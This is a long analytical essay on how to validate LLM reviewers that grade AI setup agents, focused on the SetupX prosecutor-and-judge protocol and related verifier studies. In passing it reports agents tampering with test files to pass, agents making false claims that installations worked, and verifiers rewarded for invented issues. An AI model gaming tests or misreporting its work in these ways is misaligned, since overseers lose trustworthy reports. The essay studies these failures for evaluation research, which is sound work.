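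Repeating the prosecutor's work is a better remedy for omissions. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) studied a client that gives the same long computation to several servers. If their results differ, the client finds the first step where they diverge and checks only that step. It gets the correct answer as long as one server is honest. Two prosecutors could likewise record whether each documented command works, and the judge could run every command on which they disagree. The judge would then miss a defective command only if both prosecutors recorded it as working.

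### Correcting a pass rate for reviewer errors

If f and g are known, the equation for the pass rate gives an estimate of the true success rate:

q = (p − g) / (1 − f − g).

In the example, (0.742 − 0.28) / 0.577 gives back 0.80. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The reviewer's errors shrink the differences between tools by the factor in the denominator, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 5.8 points in the pass rates. The correction restores the difference but also magnifies chance variation. With 100 projects and a pass rate of 74.2%, the standard error is 4.4 points before the correction and 7.6 points after it, so a 95% interval extends about 15 points in either direction. This interval does not include uncertainty about f and g. If the judge upholds 70% of true charges instead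 of 90%, the same pass rate implies a true success rate of 72%.

Some results show that the assumed error rates are wrong. With f = 0.143, even a tool that never fails should pass only about 86% of its runs. A score well above that would give a q greater than 1, most likely because the prosecutor brings fewer groundless charges against sound work than assumed, or because the judge dismisses more of them. If f + g reaches 1, sound and defective work pass equally often, and no correction can recover q.

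To measure f and g, the evaluator needs installations whose true condition is known. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds such cases to test programs that an LLM agent writes to verify other agents' work. Its cases for command-line tasks are the end state of a reference solution, an untouched environment, the result of stopping a reference script partway, and a finished state with one corrupted output file. The equivalents for SetupX would be a reference installation, a bare container, and copies of the reference with one package removed.

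The reference installation would show how often the review rejects sound work, which is easy to neglect when the aim is to catch defects. On one benchmark, the verifiers that the Veritas system wrote accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, so f was 0.55. Zhang and colleagues warn that real attempts by agents may be harder to judge than constructed ones. An evaluator would therefore also want to label a sample of real installations, separately for each tool because the mix of defects affects g.

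Another approach is to correct individual verdicts. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding agents problems whose tests were known to be faulty. To count the problems solved, Gomez started from the pass rate on hidden tests, removed runs that passed after the agent had tampered with the test files, and added solutions that the tests had rejected but separate validation programs found correct. Two models wrote the validation rules independently, and their rules never truly disagreed across 424 disputed runs.

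Correcting each verdict avoids assuming that the reviewer has the same error rates on every tool, but it requires a trustworthy way to settle each disputed case. For installations, that would mean something like the hand-written hidden checks in DeployBench. An evaluator who had such checks for every project would have little need for a prosecutor when scoring.

### Whose timeout was it?

Zhou and colleagues set a global limit of 3,600 seconds for each run but don't make clear whether the review counts towards the limit. This matters because the setup agent, the prosecutor and the judge can each run out of time, and only the setup agent's timeout is a result of the tool under test.

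Counting a run as a failure is reasonable if the agent is still working when time runs out, because the user doesn't have a finished installation. Work that an agent leaves unfinished is also usually defective. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour to repair faults in realistic business software. In 325 of 3,000 runs, the agent ran out of time or steps before declaring that it had finished, and the system was working again in only 8 of those 325. Installations may be different, because an agent can have everything installed and still run out of time while repeating a slow test suite.

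A timeout may not be the agent's fault. For Muse Spark 1.3, more than a third of the failures were runs that the agent had never declared finished, which Fu and colleagues attribute to slow service from the model's provider. The proportion was between a quarter and a third for the two GPT-6 models and under a tenth for most of the others. A time limit therefore lowers the scores of some models much more than others. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average pass rate in the study, is one of the more affected models.

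A larger budget doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Fu and colleagues also ran eight models at five levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, the pass rate rose by 4.6 points (interval −4.8 to 13.8), while the average cost of a run more than doubled.

Time limits inside a run can be harder to notice. In the separate SetupX study of projects that depend on several repositories, the agent had five minutes to download Label Studio's source code, which is about a gigabyte. The download timed out and left an empty directory, and the evaluators gave the run their lowest rating. The record shows a failed installation, although a time limit on one command caused the failure.

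A prosecutor's timeout does not show that the installation is defective, since the project may just have a large test suite. The judge can still return a guilty verdict by upholding at least one charge filed before the timeout. If the judge upholds none, the verdict is missing because the search was incomplete.

A time limit on the review could hurt correct installations most, because a reviewer can stop early only when there is a defect to find. *VeriCUA*, the verification system for computer-using agents, includes an example in which the task required notes on every slide of a presentation. A verifier without special training asked for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict, while *VeriCUA*'s trained verifier looked for one slide without notes, found it and stopped. If SetupX's prosecutor also stopped at the first defect, its longest reviews would be those of correct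 installations, and counting timeouts as failures would penalise them. The prosecutor's mandatory steps avoid most of this bias but take more time.

The effect of a judge timeout depends on which charges the judge has already ruled on. Once it has upheld one charge, the run fails regardless of the remaining charges. If it has dismissed two charges and runs out of time on the third, the run has no verdict, and recording a failure counts the third charge as proven even though the judge never ruled on it.

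Suppose 10% of reviews time out, regardless of whether the installation is sound. Counting them as failures lowers the pass rate in the earlier example from 74.2% to 66.8%. Applying the correction formula to that figure gives an estimated success rate of 67%, but the true rate is 80%. The formula should therefore include only runs with a verdict.

Fu and colleagues use separate clocks to avoid mixing the two kinds of delay. The agent's hour starts once the system is ready, and grading begins after the agent has stopped. SetupX could do the same by saving the container when the agent finishes and giving the review its own time limit.

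### Four ways to count a missing verdict

An evaluator can count a missing verdict as a failure, exclude the run, retry it, or report it under a separate label. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A has 78 passes, 7 guilty verdicts and 15 timeouts, and system B has 82 passes, 16 guilty verdicts and 2 timeouts. B leads 82% to 78% if timeouts count as failures, but A leads by about 92% to 84% if those runs are excluded.

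| Convention | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 78% | 82% | B |
| Exclusion | 78 of 85, or 91.8% | 82 of 98, or 83.7% | A |
| Retry, if 10 of A's 15 and 1 of B's 2 then pass | 88% | 83% | A |
| Separate label | 78% pass, 15% no verdict | 82% pass, 2% no verdict | Undecided |

If the agents caused the timeouts, the first row measures what the user wants to know, which is how often the tool delivers a working installation within the limit. If slow reviews caused them, the first row penalises A for delays it didn't cause.

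Excluding the missing runs makes sense only if they would have turned out like the rest, which is doubtful because difficult projects take longer to install and review. A tool could even raise its score by stalling on every project it is likely to fail on.

A retry replaces this assumption with new evidence, but the evaluator has to decide whether to repeat the review on a saved copy of the container, which leaves the agent's work unchanged, or to run the agent again, which gives the slower tool a second attempt at the task. The evaluator also has to set the retry rule before anyone sees the results, because retrying only disappointing runs will raise the score. In the example, if both of B's retried runs fail, A needs five of its 15 to pass to overtake B. If both of B's pass, A needs seven.

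The separate label keeps all the information. It also gives each system a range of possible scores, from the score if none of the missing runs would have passed to the score if all of them would have: 78% to 93% for A and 82% to 84% for B. The ranges overlap, so the data don't show which system is better. A benchmark that needs a single number can still use one of the other conventions, as long as it also publishes the counts.

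### How other evaluators treat missing verdicts

Incident-Arena handles errors and timeouts differently depending on their cause. Fu and colleagues retried runs that failed because of the benchmark's infrastructure or the harness, under a policy they had fixed in advance, but kept agents' timeouts as results. If a model refused a task because it resembled a cyberattack, they retried up to three times before recording a failure. A task also fails if evidence is missing or malformed at the grading stage, so a broken grader can still lower an agent's score.

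Gomez held the time budget constant across all experimental conditions, which prevents a longer limit in one condition from looking like an effect of the intervention. It doesn't determine how to count a timeout.

The judge in *VeriCUA* can answer "success", "failure" or "uncertain". During training, a final answer of "uncertain" or an unreadable output earns a reward of −1.0, the lowest possible. A wrong verdict earns −0.7, or −0.3 if the judge had first gathered evidence in the live environment. Guessing therefore always earns a higher reward than answering "uncertain". The training reduced unresolved verdicts from 1.9% to 0.4%, but some of the verdicts that replaced them may be guesses. When the system later grades an agent, the agent gets no reward for a verdict of "uncertain", the same as for "failure".

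In Veritas, Zhang and colleagues use the harshest convention, replacing each missing verdict with the opposite of the correct label. A missing verdict on sound work therefore counts as a false failure, and one on defective work counts as a false pass. They measure agreement with the correct labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On one benchmark, the verifiers written with a coding tool called pi had a kappa of 0.671, the highest of any tool, when only cases with a verdict were counted. They gave no verdict in 67 of 189 cases, and including those lowered the kappa to 0.048.

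Such a penalty makes sense in that study because it tests the verifier, and a verifier that doesn't run is useless. SetupX tests the setup tool, so the same penalty would count the reviewer's breakdowns against the tool.

*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents carry out dangerous operations on a real computer, combines retries with exclusion. Its judges give a label of −1 when a check is ambiguous or times out. The researchers retry each of these cases three times and leave any that remain unresolved out of the denominator. In the main set of tests, the model with the most unresolved cases had 1.14%. Because retries left so few, counting them as safe or dangerous instead of excluding them would change that model's rate of dangerous actions, 40.64%, by less than a percentage point in either direction.

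It is dangerous to record a failed review as one that found nothing. Song's experiment initially did this with 14 review sessions, five of which had timed out or crashed and nine of which had produced unreadable output. Song discovered the error in an audit and excluded the sessions, reasoning that a failed call is not a review. Eight of the 14 came from a single condition with 90 sessions, and the comparison between reviewers who saw the original requirements and those who didn't depended on how the failures were scored.

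An empty review counts as a pass under the prosecutor and judge rule, whereas in Song's study it lowered the reviewer's own score. If the prosecutor failed in 8 of every 90 runs and the software recorded "no charges" each time, false passes in the earlier example would rise from 28% to 34%, and the pass rate from 74.2% to 76.5%. If the same failures were counted against the tool, the pass rate would be 67.6%. According to the caption in the SetupX paper, missing data count as failure, which guards against undeserved passes as long as the software recognises that the data are missing. A run with an unreadable list of charges would still pass if the software parsed the list as empty.

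A simple safeguard is to require the prosecutor to say explicitly when it has found nothing and to show the output of each mandatory step. *Veritas* also tests each new verifier, before using it, on a case known to be wrong, such as an environment in which the agent has done no work. If the verifier crashes or accepts the case, the system regenerates the verifier once. SetupX could similarly test its prosecutor on a bare container, where a failure to file charges would clearly show that the prosecutor is broken.

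## What the protocol found on 100 software repositories

Zhou and colleagues used the protocol to compare eight systems that install Python projects. Each system tried once to install each of 100 projects, and the prosecutor and judge then reviewed the resulting container. The full version of SetupX passed on 92 projects, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on 73, and the weakest system on 38. The paper does not compare these verdicts with human labels, so it is unknown how many of the 92 installations work, or how many of the rejected ones do.

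### The projects and the systems

Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues (2025) collected 329 active Python projects from GitHub for their benchmark, *EnvBench*, and left out any that a simple fixed script could install. Zhou and colleagues chose 100 of these projects: 44 of low difficulty, 37 of medium and 19 of high. Every run started in a fresh Ubuntu container and had a limit of 3,600 seconds.

SetupX uses a database of 600 lessons from earlier installations, called an experience store. Before the evaluation, Zhou and colleagues removed all lessons that came from the 100 test projects. They also tested SetupX without the store. The other six systems were three general coding agents (Claude Code, OpenCode and Qwen Code) and three specialised installers (ExecutionAgent, Repo2Run and an agent from EnvBench).

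All eight ran on Alibaba's qwen3.5-plus model, as did the prosecutor and the judge. "Claude Code" therefore means Anthropic's harness around a Qwen model, and its score doesn't measure how the product performs with a Claude model.

| System | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SetupX with its store | 92% | 85–96% |
| SetupX without the store | 82% | 73–88% |
| Claude Code | 73% | 64–81% |
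| ExecutionAgent | 59% | 49–68% |
| Repo2Run | 45% | 36–55% |
| EnvBench's agent | 38% | 29–48% |

Claude Code was the strongest of the three general agents. The Wilson intervals account for chance variation in 100 yes-or-no results, but not for reviewers' mistakes.

### How firm the differences are

SetupX's 19-point lead over Claude Code has a 95% interval of about 9 to 29 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The store's ten-point contribution is less certain, with an interval of 1 to 19 points.

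The results for individual projects allow a better test of the store. Two projects, trax and neuralforecast, passed without the store and failed with it. Because the full system passed ten more projects in total, at least 12 must have failed without the store and passed with it. If the store made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time. As many as six projects may have got worse with the store, but no more, because at least two of the full system's eight failures also failed without it. The split would then be 16 to 6, and one at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The store probably helps, but it is unclear how much.

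On the 19 hardest projects, the full system passed only three more than Claude Code, 15 to 12. Zhou and colleagues also report that it led the version without the store by seven percentage points on these projects, which is impossible if both were scored on all 19. If that version had passed 14, the lead would be five points, and if it had passed 13, eleven. The figure may be a mistake, or one run may have been left out of the count, since 13 passes out of 18 would give a seven-point lead.

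Agents can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and a single run per project can't measure that variation. *PIPer* (2025), a study of a small model trained to write installation scripts, averages most of its EnvBench results over five runs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated single runs and leave repeated evaluation to future work.

Single runs are a bigger problem for the smaller comparisons. SetupX normally retrieves ten lessons by similarity and has a model pick three. Without the picking step, the pass rate fell from 92% to 86%. When the researchers added 1,770 synthetic misleading lessons, the pass rate was 88% with the picking step and 81% without it. Picking helped by six or seven points both times, which is some evidence that it works, but each difference is only a handful of projects.

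### What the pass rates imply about reviewer errors

Even without human labels, the pass rates limit how often the reviewers can be wrong. In the formula from the previous section, the pass rate p is a weighted average of 1 − f, the pass rate of sound installations, and g, the pass rate of defective ones. If sound installations pass at least as often as defective ones, p is at most 1 − f and at least g. SetupX's pass rate of 92% therefore means that the reviewers wrongly reject at most 8% of its sound installations, and the 38% pass rate of EnvBench's agent means that they accept at most 38% of its defective ones. Allowing for chance variation raises these limits to about 15% and 48%.

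If the error rates are the same for every system, both limits apply to all of them. Ignoring chance variation, the true success rates then lie in these ranges:

| System | Pass rate | Possible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SetupX with its store | 92% | 87–100% |
| Claude Code | 73% | 56–79% |
| EnvBench's agent | 38% | 0–41% |

If the reviewers made errors at the same rates for both systems, those errors would shrink the measured difference, so SetupX's true lead over Claude Code would be between 19 and 35 points. Reviewer error could explain the whole lead only if the rates differed between the systems. For example, both could have a true success rate of 85% if the reviewers accepted 47% of SetupX's defective installations and rejected none of its sound ones, but accepted none of Claude Code's defective installations and rejected 14% of its sound ones. That would be a large bias, but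 a smaller one could account for part of the lead.

### Why the reviewers might favour SetupX

The most likely source of such bias is the verifier in SetupX's first phase, which applies much the same test as the prosecutor. SetupX's agent can use the verifier's feedback while it works, but for the general coding agents, the verifier checks their work only after they have stopped.

Part of this advantage is legitimate, since an agent that tests its work and fixes the failures will produce better installations. But the agent can also adapt to the standard later used to score it. The version without the store beat Claude Code by nine points, and the study can't separate the effect of better installations from that of a better fit to the reviewers. Giving Claude Code the same verifier while it works would help show how much of the lead comes from that feedback.

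The experience store may add to the bias, because SetupX draws lessons partly from the prosecutor's charges in earlier runs. Some of those lessons may be good general advice, but others may only teach the agent what this prosecutor objects to.

Differences in how systems arrange an installation could also affect the prosecutor's findings. In the separate study of connected projects, Qwen Code put one project's packages in a virtual environment that the default `python` command didn't use. The human evaluators called this a cosmetic fault, but a prosecutor that ran the default command could treat it as a serious defect.

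Using the same model for every agent removes one source of unfairness, because no system's agent is more closely related to the reviewers than another's. Sharing a model may still raise all the scores, because the prosecutor has the same gaps in knowledge as the setup agents.

### The gap between self-claims and verdicts

Zhou and colleagues justify the protocol mainly by comparing its verdicts with the self-claims of the three specialised installers. These self-claims were a successful container build, an install command that exited with code 0, and a success status from the program that ran the installer. The self-claimed success rates were 23 to 52 percentage points higher than the protocol's pass rates. The gap was largest for EnvBench's agent, which had a self-claimed success rate of 90% and a pass rate of 38%.

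The 90% figure is hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues say it is the share of projects that pass pyright, a tool that reads Python code without running it and reports imports it can't resolve. EnvBench's own criterion requires an exit code of 0 and no missing imports. The best agent that Eliseeva and colleagues tested, built on GPT-4o, got an exit code of 0 on 94% of projects but met the full criterion on only 6.69%. Even scripts that two experienced developers wrote by hand met it on only 20 of 30 projects. Some of the remaining failures came from obsolete dependencies, and others from imports that pyright can't follow.

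Results with newer models are also well below 90%. In *HerAgent*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 in a system that repeatedly runs and repairs an installation script. The system met the pyright criterion on 42 of 96 EnvBench projects in a single attempt. Zhou and colleagues may have chosen easier projects, but their 90% looks much more like the share of scripts that returned exit code zero. If so, the 52-point gap shows that an exit code is weak evidence, as Eliseeva and colleagues had already found, not that EnvBench's full test accepts that many broken installations.

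The protocol can also be more lenient than the pyright test. For the guardrails project, the developers' handwritten script left four imports unresolved, so it failed EnvBench's criterion. Under the protocol, five of the eight systems passed on guardrails. The judge can excuse an unresolved import if it belongs to an optional feature, but pyright can't.

#### Stricter definitions

Grading the same installations by different definitions of success can produce very different scores. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels: the dependencies install, the tests run, and the project's main program or an integration test runs. On 122 projects from Repo2Run's benchmark, their system reached the second level on 110 and the third on 55, half as many. The drop was smaller on two other benchmarks, from 41 projects to 33 and from 34 to 25.

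Their definition is lenient in another respect. A level counts as reached if at least one of its commands succeeds:

reached(level) ⇔ for some command c in the level, c succeeds.

SetupX's definition covers *every* runnable item. If one documented command works but another crashes because a package is missing, the installation can reach Li and colleagues' top level and still be guilty under the protocol.

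Scores from different benchmarks don't show which grader is stricter. Chen and colleagues' system, EnvPilot, needs only a completed test run to count as successful, and it also has a store of past lessons. Yet it scored 75% on 112 projects in nine programming languages, while SetupX scored 92% under what seems to be a more demanding standard.

#### Hidden defects

*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also shows, without relying on an LLM judge, that installations which look finished often don't work. Four agents installed 44 machine-learning projects, and hidden scripts then tested the frozen containers. With Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the installed framework could detect the graphics processor in 41 of 44 projects, but the project's own training or inference program ran on a graphics processor in only 18 of 43. The scripts disproved 20 of that agent's claims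 that a capability worked. An agent running GPT-5.1-Codex made only four such false claims, mainly because it left fields blank when it was unsure.

In one of these projects, the mmcv library could be imported, but training crashed because a compiled part of the library was missing. Neither an exit code nor a prosecutor that checked only the import would reveal this defect. These projects depend on graphics hardware and are probably harder to install than most of the SetupX sample, so the failure rates don't apply to that sample.

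The SetupX failure analysis also points to real defects, among other causes. Of Repo2Run's 55 failures, about 22 involved an invalid or incomplete package installation. About 14 involved a "verification strategy mismatch", which may mean the tool tested the project incorrectly. The shares for the four published categories add up to 74%, so at least a quarter of the failures fit none of them.

Reviewer error probably explains little of EnvBench's gap if the error rates are the same for all systems. Under the limits above, at most about three of its agent's 62 rejections would be false failures. But the choice of container may have put that agent at a disadvantage. EnvBench normally runs its scripts in a container with several Python versions and package managers already installed, whereas Zhou and colleagues report using a fresh Ubuntu container. A script that relied on the preinstalled tools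 would fail for a reason unrelated to the agent's skill. Checking whether this happened would require inspecting a sample of the rejected containers.

### Why a stronger model did not raise the score

Zhou and colleagues also replaced qwen3.5-plus with Claude Opus 4.6 in the full system. The cost rose more than tenfold, but the pass rate stayed at 92%. They conclude that, at this scale, the system's design and the quality of the retrieved lessons matter more than the model's ability.

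The measure may instead have a ceiling below 100%. If the reviewers wrongly reject 8% of sound installations, a perfect agent scores 92%. Some projects may also be impossible to pass. All eight systems failed on django-lfs and staged-recipes, and staged-recipes appears to be conda-forge's collection of packaging recipes, not a program to install. If the same eight projects failed with both models, a ceiling would be the better explanation, but for Opus the paper gives only the total, not which projects failed.

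The result is also compatible with a modest improvement that the study was too small to detect. With 100 projects per model, chance alone could shift the difference by about eight points either way.

It is also unclear whether Opus replaced the reviewers as well as the setup agent. If it did, a better prosecutor may have found defects that the Qwen prosecutor missed, which would hide an improvement in the installations. If the reviewers stayed on Qwen, they may have caught more of the agent's mistakes because they no longer shared its blind spots. The authors' explanation may still be right, but one unchanged pass rate is weak evidence for it.

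### Human ratings of connected projects

Zhou and colleagues considered the 22 tasks with several connected repositories beyond the scope of any single adjudication protocol, and used human evaluators for them. The three evaluators rated each installation independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked, among other things, that the main package could be imported, that the test framework could find the tests, and that the connected services were running.

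| Rating | Meaning | SetupX | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything works, including the connections | 6 | 1 |
| Mostly | The main use works, with one or two minor gaps | 11 | 16 |
| Partial | Some core parts are missing | 4 | 3 |
| Shallow | The project was not really installed | 1 | 2 |

The comparison depends on how complete an installation must be to count as a success. If it only has to support the project's main use, SetupX and Qwen Code tie at 17 of 22. If any gap counts as a failure, as any upheld charge does in the protocol, SetupX succeeds on six tasks and Qwen Code on one. SetupX got "Mostly" on the one task where Qwen Code got "Full", so the systems differ on seven tasks under this stricter standard. A split at least as uneven as six to one would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

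Some ratings also depended on what the agent did during the run, even when the finished installations were similar. For the database client terminusdb-client-python, both agents installed the client and started the server it needs. SetupX then ran the integration tests, 122 of which passed, and received "Full". Qwen Code stopped after confirming that the test framework could find 1,499 tests and received "Mostly", though its installation might have passed the same integration tests. In another task, a process left over from an earlier task occupied a network port that Qwen Code's installation needed. This was a fault in the experiment, but it counted against the agent.

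These ratings don't validate the protocol, because Zhou and colleagues never ran the prosecutor and judge on the same containers. Doing so on the 100 single projects, where the protocol is meant to apply, would have been more useful.

### What a validation study would have to measure

Measuring the error rates requires people to label a sample of accepted and rejected installations from each system without knowing the system or the verdict. Measuring a false-failure rate near 8% to within five points takes about 113 sound installations, and measuring a false-pass rate near 28% to within ten points takes about 77 defective ones. At the half-hour of expert time per run that Zhuge and colleagues needed, labelling all 190 would take roughly 95 hours. This would give average error rates, but reliable rates for each system would need several times as many labels.

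The evaluators should also label each charge, to separate defects the prosecutor missed from charges the judge wrongly dismissed. Human labellers may overlook defects too, so the evaluators should plant defects in some containers, such as a library that imports correctly but lacks its compiled part. Repeating the review on saved copies of the containers would show how often the verdict changes for the same installation.

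The SetupX repository contains the rulings on the three specialised installers. Outside researchers could start by reading the charges against EnvBench's agent and trying to reproduce each one.

A validation study should also include a single reviewer with the same model, tools and time as the prosecutor and judge combined. Zhou and colleagues compared their protocol only with self-claims, and almost any reviewer that runs commands in the container should do better than an exit code. Their results therefore don't show whether splitting the work between a prosecutor and a judge improves the verdicts.

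## Experiments on checking the charges a reviewer makes

The SetupX study doesn't isolate what the judge contributes, but researchers in mathematics, code review and computer security have tested similar second checks. Such a check is useful if it removes many false findings and few real ones. An experiment should therefore count both the false and the real findings removed, but several count only one of these.

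### Why a reviewer may invent problems

A reviewer can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and training can reward it for doing so. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe this weakness in a model that they trained to grade mathematical proofs. Their verifier reads a proof, lists its issues and gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier earned a reward for matching them:

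R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's.

This reward ignores the list of issues. Suppose a proof divides by zero in line 4, and the expert gives it 0. A verifier that also gives 0 earns the full reward, even if it misses the error in line 4 and objects to a valid step in line 9 instead. This is a lucky conviction like those described earlier, but here training reinforces it.

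The remedy is meta-verification, in which a second model checks whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. To train this meta-verifier, experts graded a set of the verifier's written analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model earned a reward for matching their grades. Shao and colleagues then continued training the verifier with the reward

R = R_format · R_score · R_meta,

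where R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 if not, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the formula multiplies the three terms, a correct score with a wholly invented issue now earns nothing.

On proofs outside the training set, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. However, the meta-verifier did the grading, and the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from it. Part of the rise may therefore come from a style of analysis that the meta-verifier overrates, and grades from the human experts would have been better evidence. The accuracy of the verifier's scores did not change. If the grades are right and the verifier did invent fewer issues after this training, an experiment that measures only the accuracy of verdicts can miss invented issues entirely.

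### Turning checked charges into a label

Shao and colleagues later used meta-verification to label new proofs without experts. For each proof, the verifier writes n independent analyses. Every analysis that reports an issue goes through m meta-verification checks and counts as valid if most of the checks confirm its findings. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed issue, the proof gets a 1. Otherwise, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

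In an invented example, n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2. Three analyses give a proof 0, one gives it 0.5, and four find nothing wrong. The four analyses that report issues get five checks each. If the checks confirm two of the three analyses that gave 0, the label is 0. If they confirm only one of those three, the proof gets no label. If they confirm none of the four that report issues, the label is 1.

Raising the threshold k protects sound proofs. Suppose three analyses wrongly give a sound proof 0, and each check wrongly confirms a false issue 20% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five checks then confirms a false analysis 5.8% of the time. With k = 1, about 16% of such proofs would get a 0. With k = 2, only 1% would, and another 15% would go to an expert or be left out. The SetupX rule corresponds roughly to m = 1 and k = 1, which would fail 49% of sound installations under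 the same assumptions. Raising m doesn't help, though, if a false issue is convincing enough to mislead every check.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figure. They justify the procedure by arguing that checking a reported issue is easier than finding one, which is also the idea behind the prosecutor and judge protocol. They also found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in a single answer tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

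The finished system attempted 24 problems from three contests, and mathematicians assessed its best proofs. The proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 verification attempts, and for the other problems the model typically identified real issues in its own work. This suggests that passing all 64 attempts is a good sign that a proof is correct, but it doesn't show how much meta-verification contributed.

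### Repeated passes before acceptance

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a similar check by instructing a model rather than training one. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students that requires full proofs. In the pipeline, a model writes a solution and tries to improve it. A verifier then checks it step by step and writes a bug report that classes each issue as a critical error or a gap in the justification. Its instructions forbid it to fix any of them. In an optional step, the model reviews the bug report and deletes issues that aren't real. The model then revises the solution, and the verifier checks it again. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes verification five times.

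Huang and Yang describe the verifier's typical mistakes based on long use, but give no error rates. It seldom misses a critical error, and a few more runs usually catch any that it does miss. An error it labels critical may be less serious, but almost always needs some revision. Its most common false alarms are "gaps" that a mathematician would consider too trivial to explain.

Requiring a solution to pass five checks makes it hard for both flawed and sound solutions to get through. If the verifier misses a flaw 30% of the time and its errors are independent, a flawed solution passes all five checks only 0.2% of the time. If it also wrongly flags sound work in 10% of checks, a sound solution passes all five only 59% of the time. The pipeline can tolerate this because the model gets another round after a rejection and can explain the disputed step more clearly. SetupX, however, judges a finished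 installation only once, so a false alarm that the judge fails to catch is final.

With each of three models, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025. When the same models instead chose the best of 32 attempts, their scores ranged from 21.4% to 38.1%. The improvement comes from the whole pipeline, including the repeated rewriting, so it doesn't show how much reviewing the bug report helps.

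### How many false findings the second check removes

In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) had an agent search deliberately vulnerable web applications for security flaws. In some runs, a second model checked each proposed finding against the recorded evidence before it could enter the report. Moutesidis fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, and counted how many false findings and how many real ones this check removed.

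In 20 runs on one application, the median precision of the reports was 47.1% with the second check and 35.3% without it. Another 40 runs on two applications measured the effect of the second model separately from that of the software's fixed rules. The rules alone removed no false findings, so the second model did nearly all the filtering. With both in place, the system kept 76 of 81 real findings (93.8%) but removed only 22.6% of the false ones.

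For a person reading the report, this is a modest improvement with a small downside. Under the SetupX pass rule, such a judge would be almost useless, because a sound installation with three groundless charges would fail about 99% of the time. SetupX's 92% pass rate means its judge must be better than this, unless the prosecutor hardly ever files groundless charges against sound work. One likely difference is that the SetupX judge can rerun the failing command, whereas Moutesidis's verifier relied on evidence the agent had already recorded.

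That reliance also led the verifier to reject a real finding. In one run, the agent had taken over another user's account, but the software had masked the part of the record that identified the account. The verifier had to quote this evidence word for word but could not find it. Moutesidis had aimed to show with 95% confidence that the system keeps at least 90% of real findings, but the lower bound was 87.5%.

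These figures also depend on a grader from the same family of models as the agent and the verifier, and a human check is still pending. In a pilot study, the grader wrongly marked many findings as false because it saw only a summary of each one and the proof was stored elsewhere. This briefly made the runs with every safeguard switched on look like the worst.

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) reports a larger reduction. CAPE trains models to meet written requirements. To check properties such as the validity of an argument, it uses a verifier that lists specific issues. A second model scores each issue, and the system keeps those above a threshold. The paper reports that verifiers invent issues 19% of the time without this check and 4% of the time with it. It does not say alongside these figures who decided that an issue was invented, or how many real issues fell below the threshold. A very strict threshold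 would also produce a low rate of invented issues, but it would remove most of the real ones too.

### When the two models have to agree

Unlike SetupX's prosecutor, which can't answer the judge, the reviewer in *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) can reply to its critic. The reviewer comments on a piece of code, and the critic says whether each comment is correct and whether the reviewer missed anything. The reviewer then revises its comments or defends them, and the two models continue until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds.

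Qiu and Gill tested this on 100 real code changes from GitHub. Another model compared the comments with those of the original human reviewers and calculated F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. One reviewer working alone scored 0.495, and adding the critic lowered the score to 0.457. MARS, an earlier design in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth model combines their reports, scored 0.501.

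Two examples suggest why the critic made things worse. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug and two or three doubtful concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another doubtful concern. In the other, the reviewer approved code that had a bug, and the critic correctly objected. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, since the agreement looks like independent confirmation but comes from pressure to agree.

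Qiu and Gill then changed only the instructions. The critic had to agree with a comment, cite code that contradicted it, or raise a concern without such code. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed the bug or drop the comment. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. But they wrote the new rule after studying failures on this benchmark, so part of the gain may not carry over to other code. The human comments used for scoring are also incomplete, so a reviewer loses precision when it finds a bug the humans missed.

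The SetupX judge can't give in to a confident reply from the prosecutor, because the prosecutor doesn't get to reply. It could still accept doubtful charges, as the critic did in the first example. In a separate software repair test, a reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function on its own, which the task had not mentioned. The critic did not reject the concern as irrelevant, and the coding agent made an unnecessary change that broke the solution. A judge likewise has to check whether an alleged problem matters for the task, even when the facts in the charge are true.

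### Testing a charge instead of counting votes

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a more extreme case of false agreement. Over 31 days, Agarwal used groups of agents to search for defects in widely used software and technical standards, and instructed some of the agents to disprove every candidate defect. All ten reviewers of one candidate agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that would let attackers decrypt messages by observing how the software handles malformed ones. Another agent compiled and tested the library and found that the flaw did not exist.

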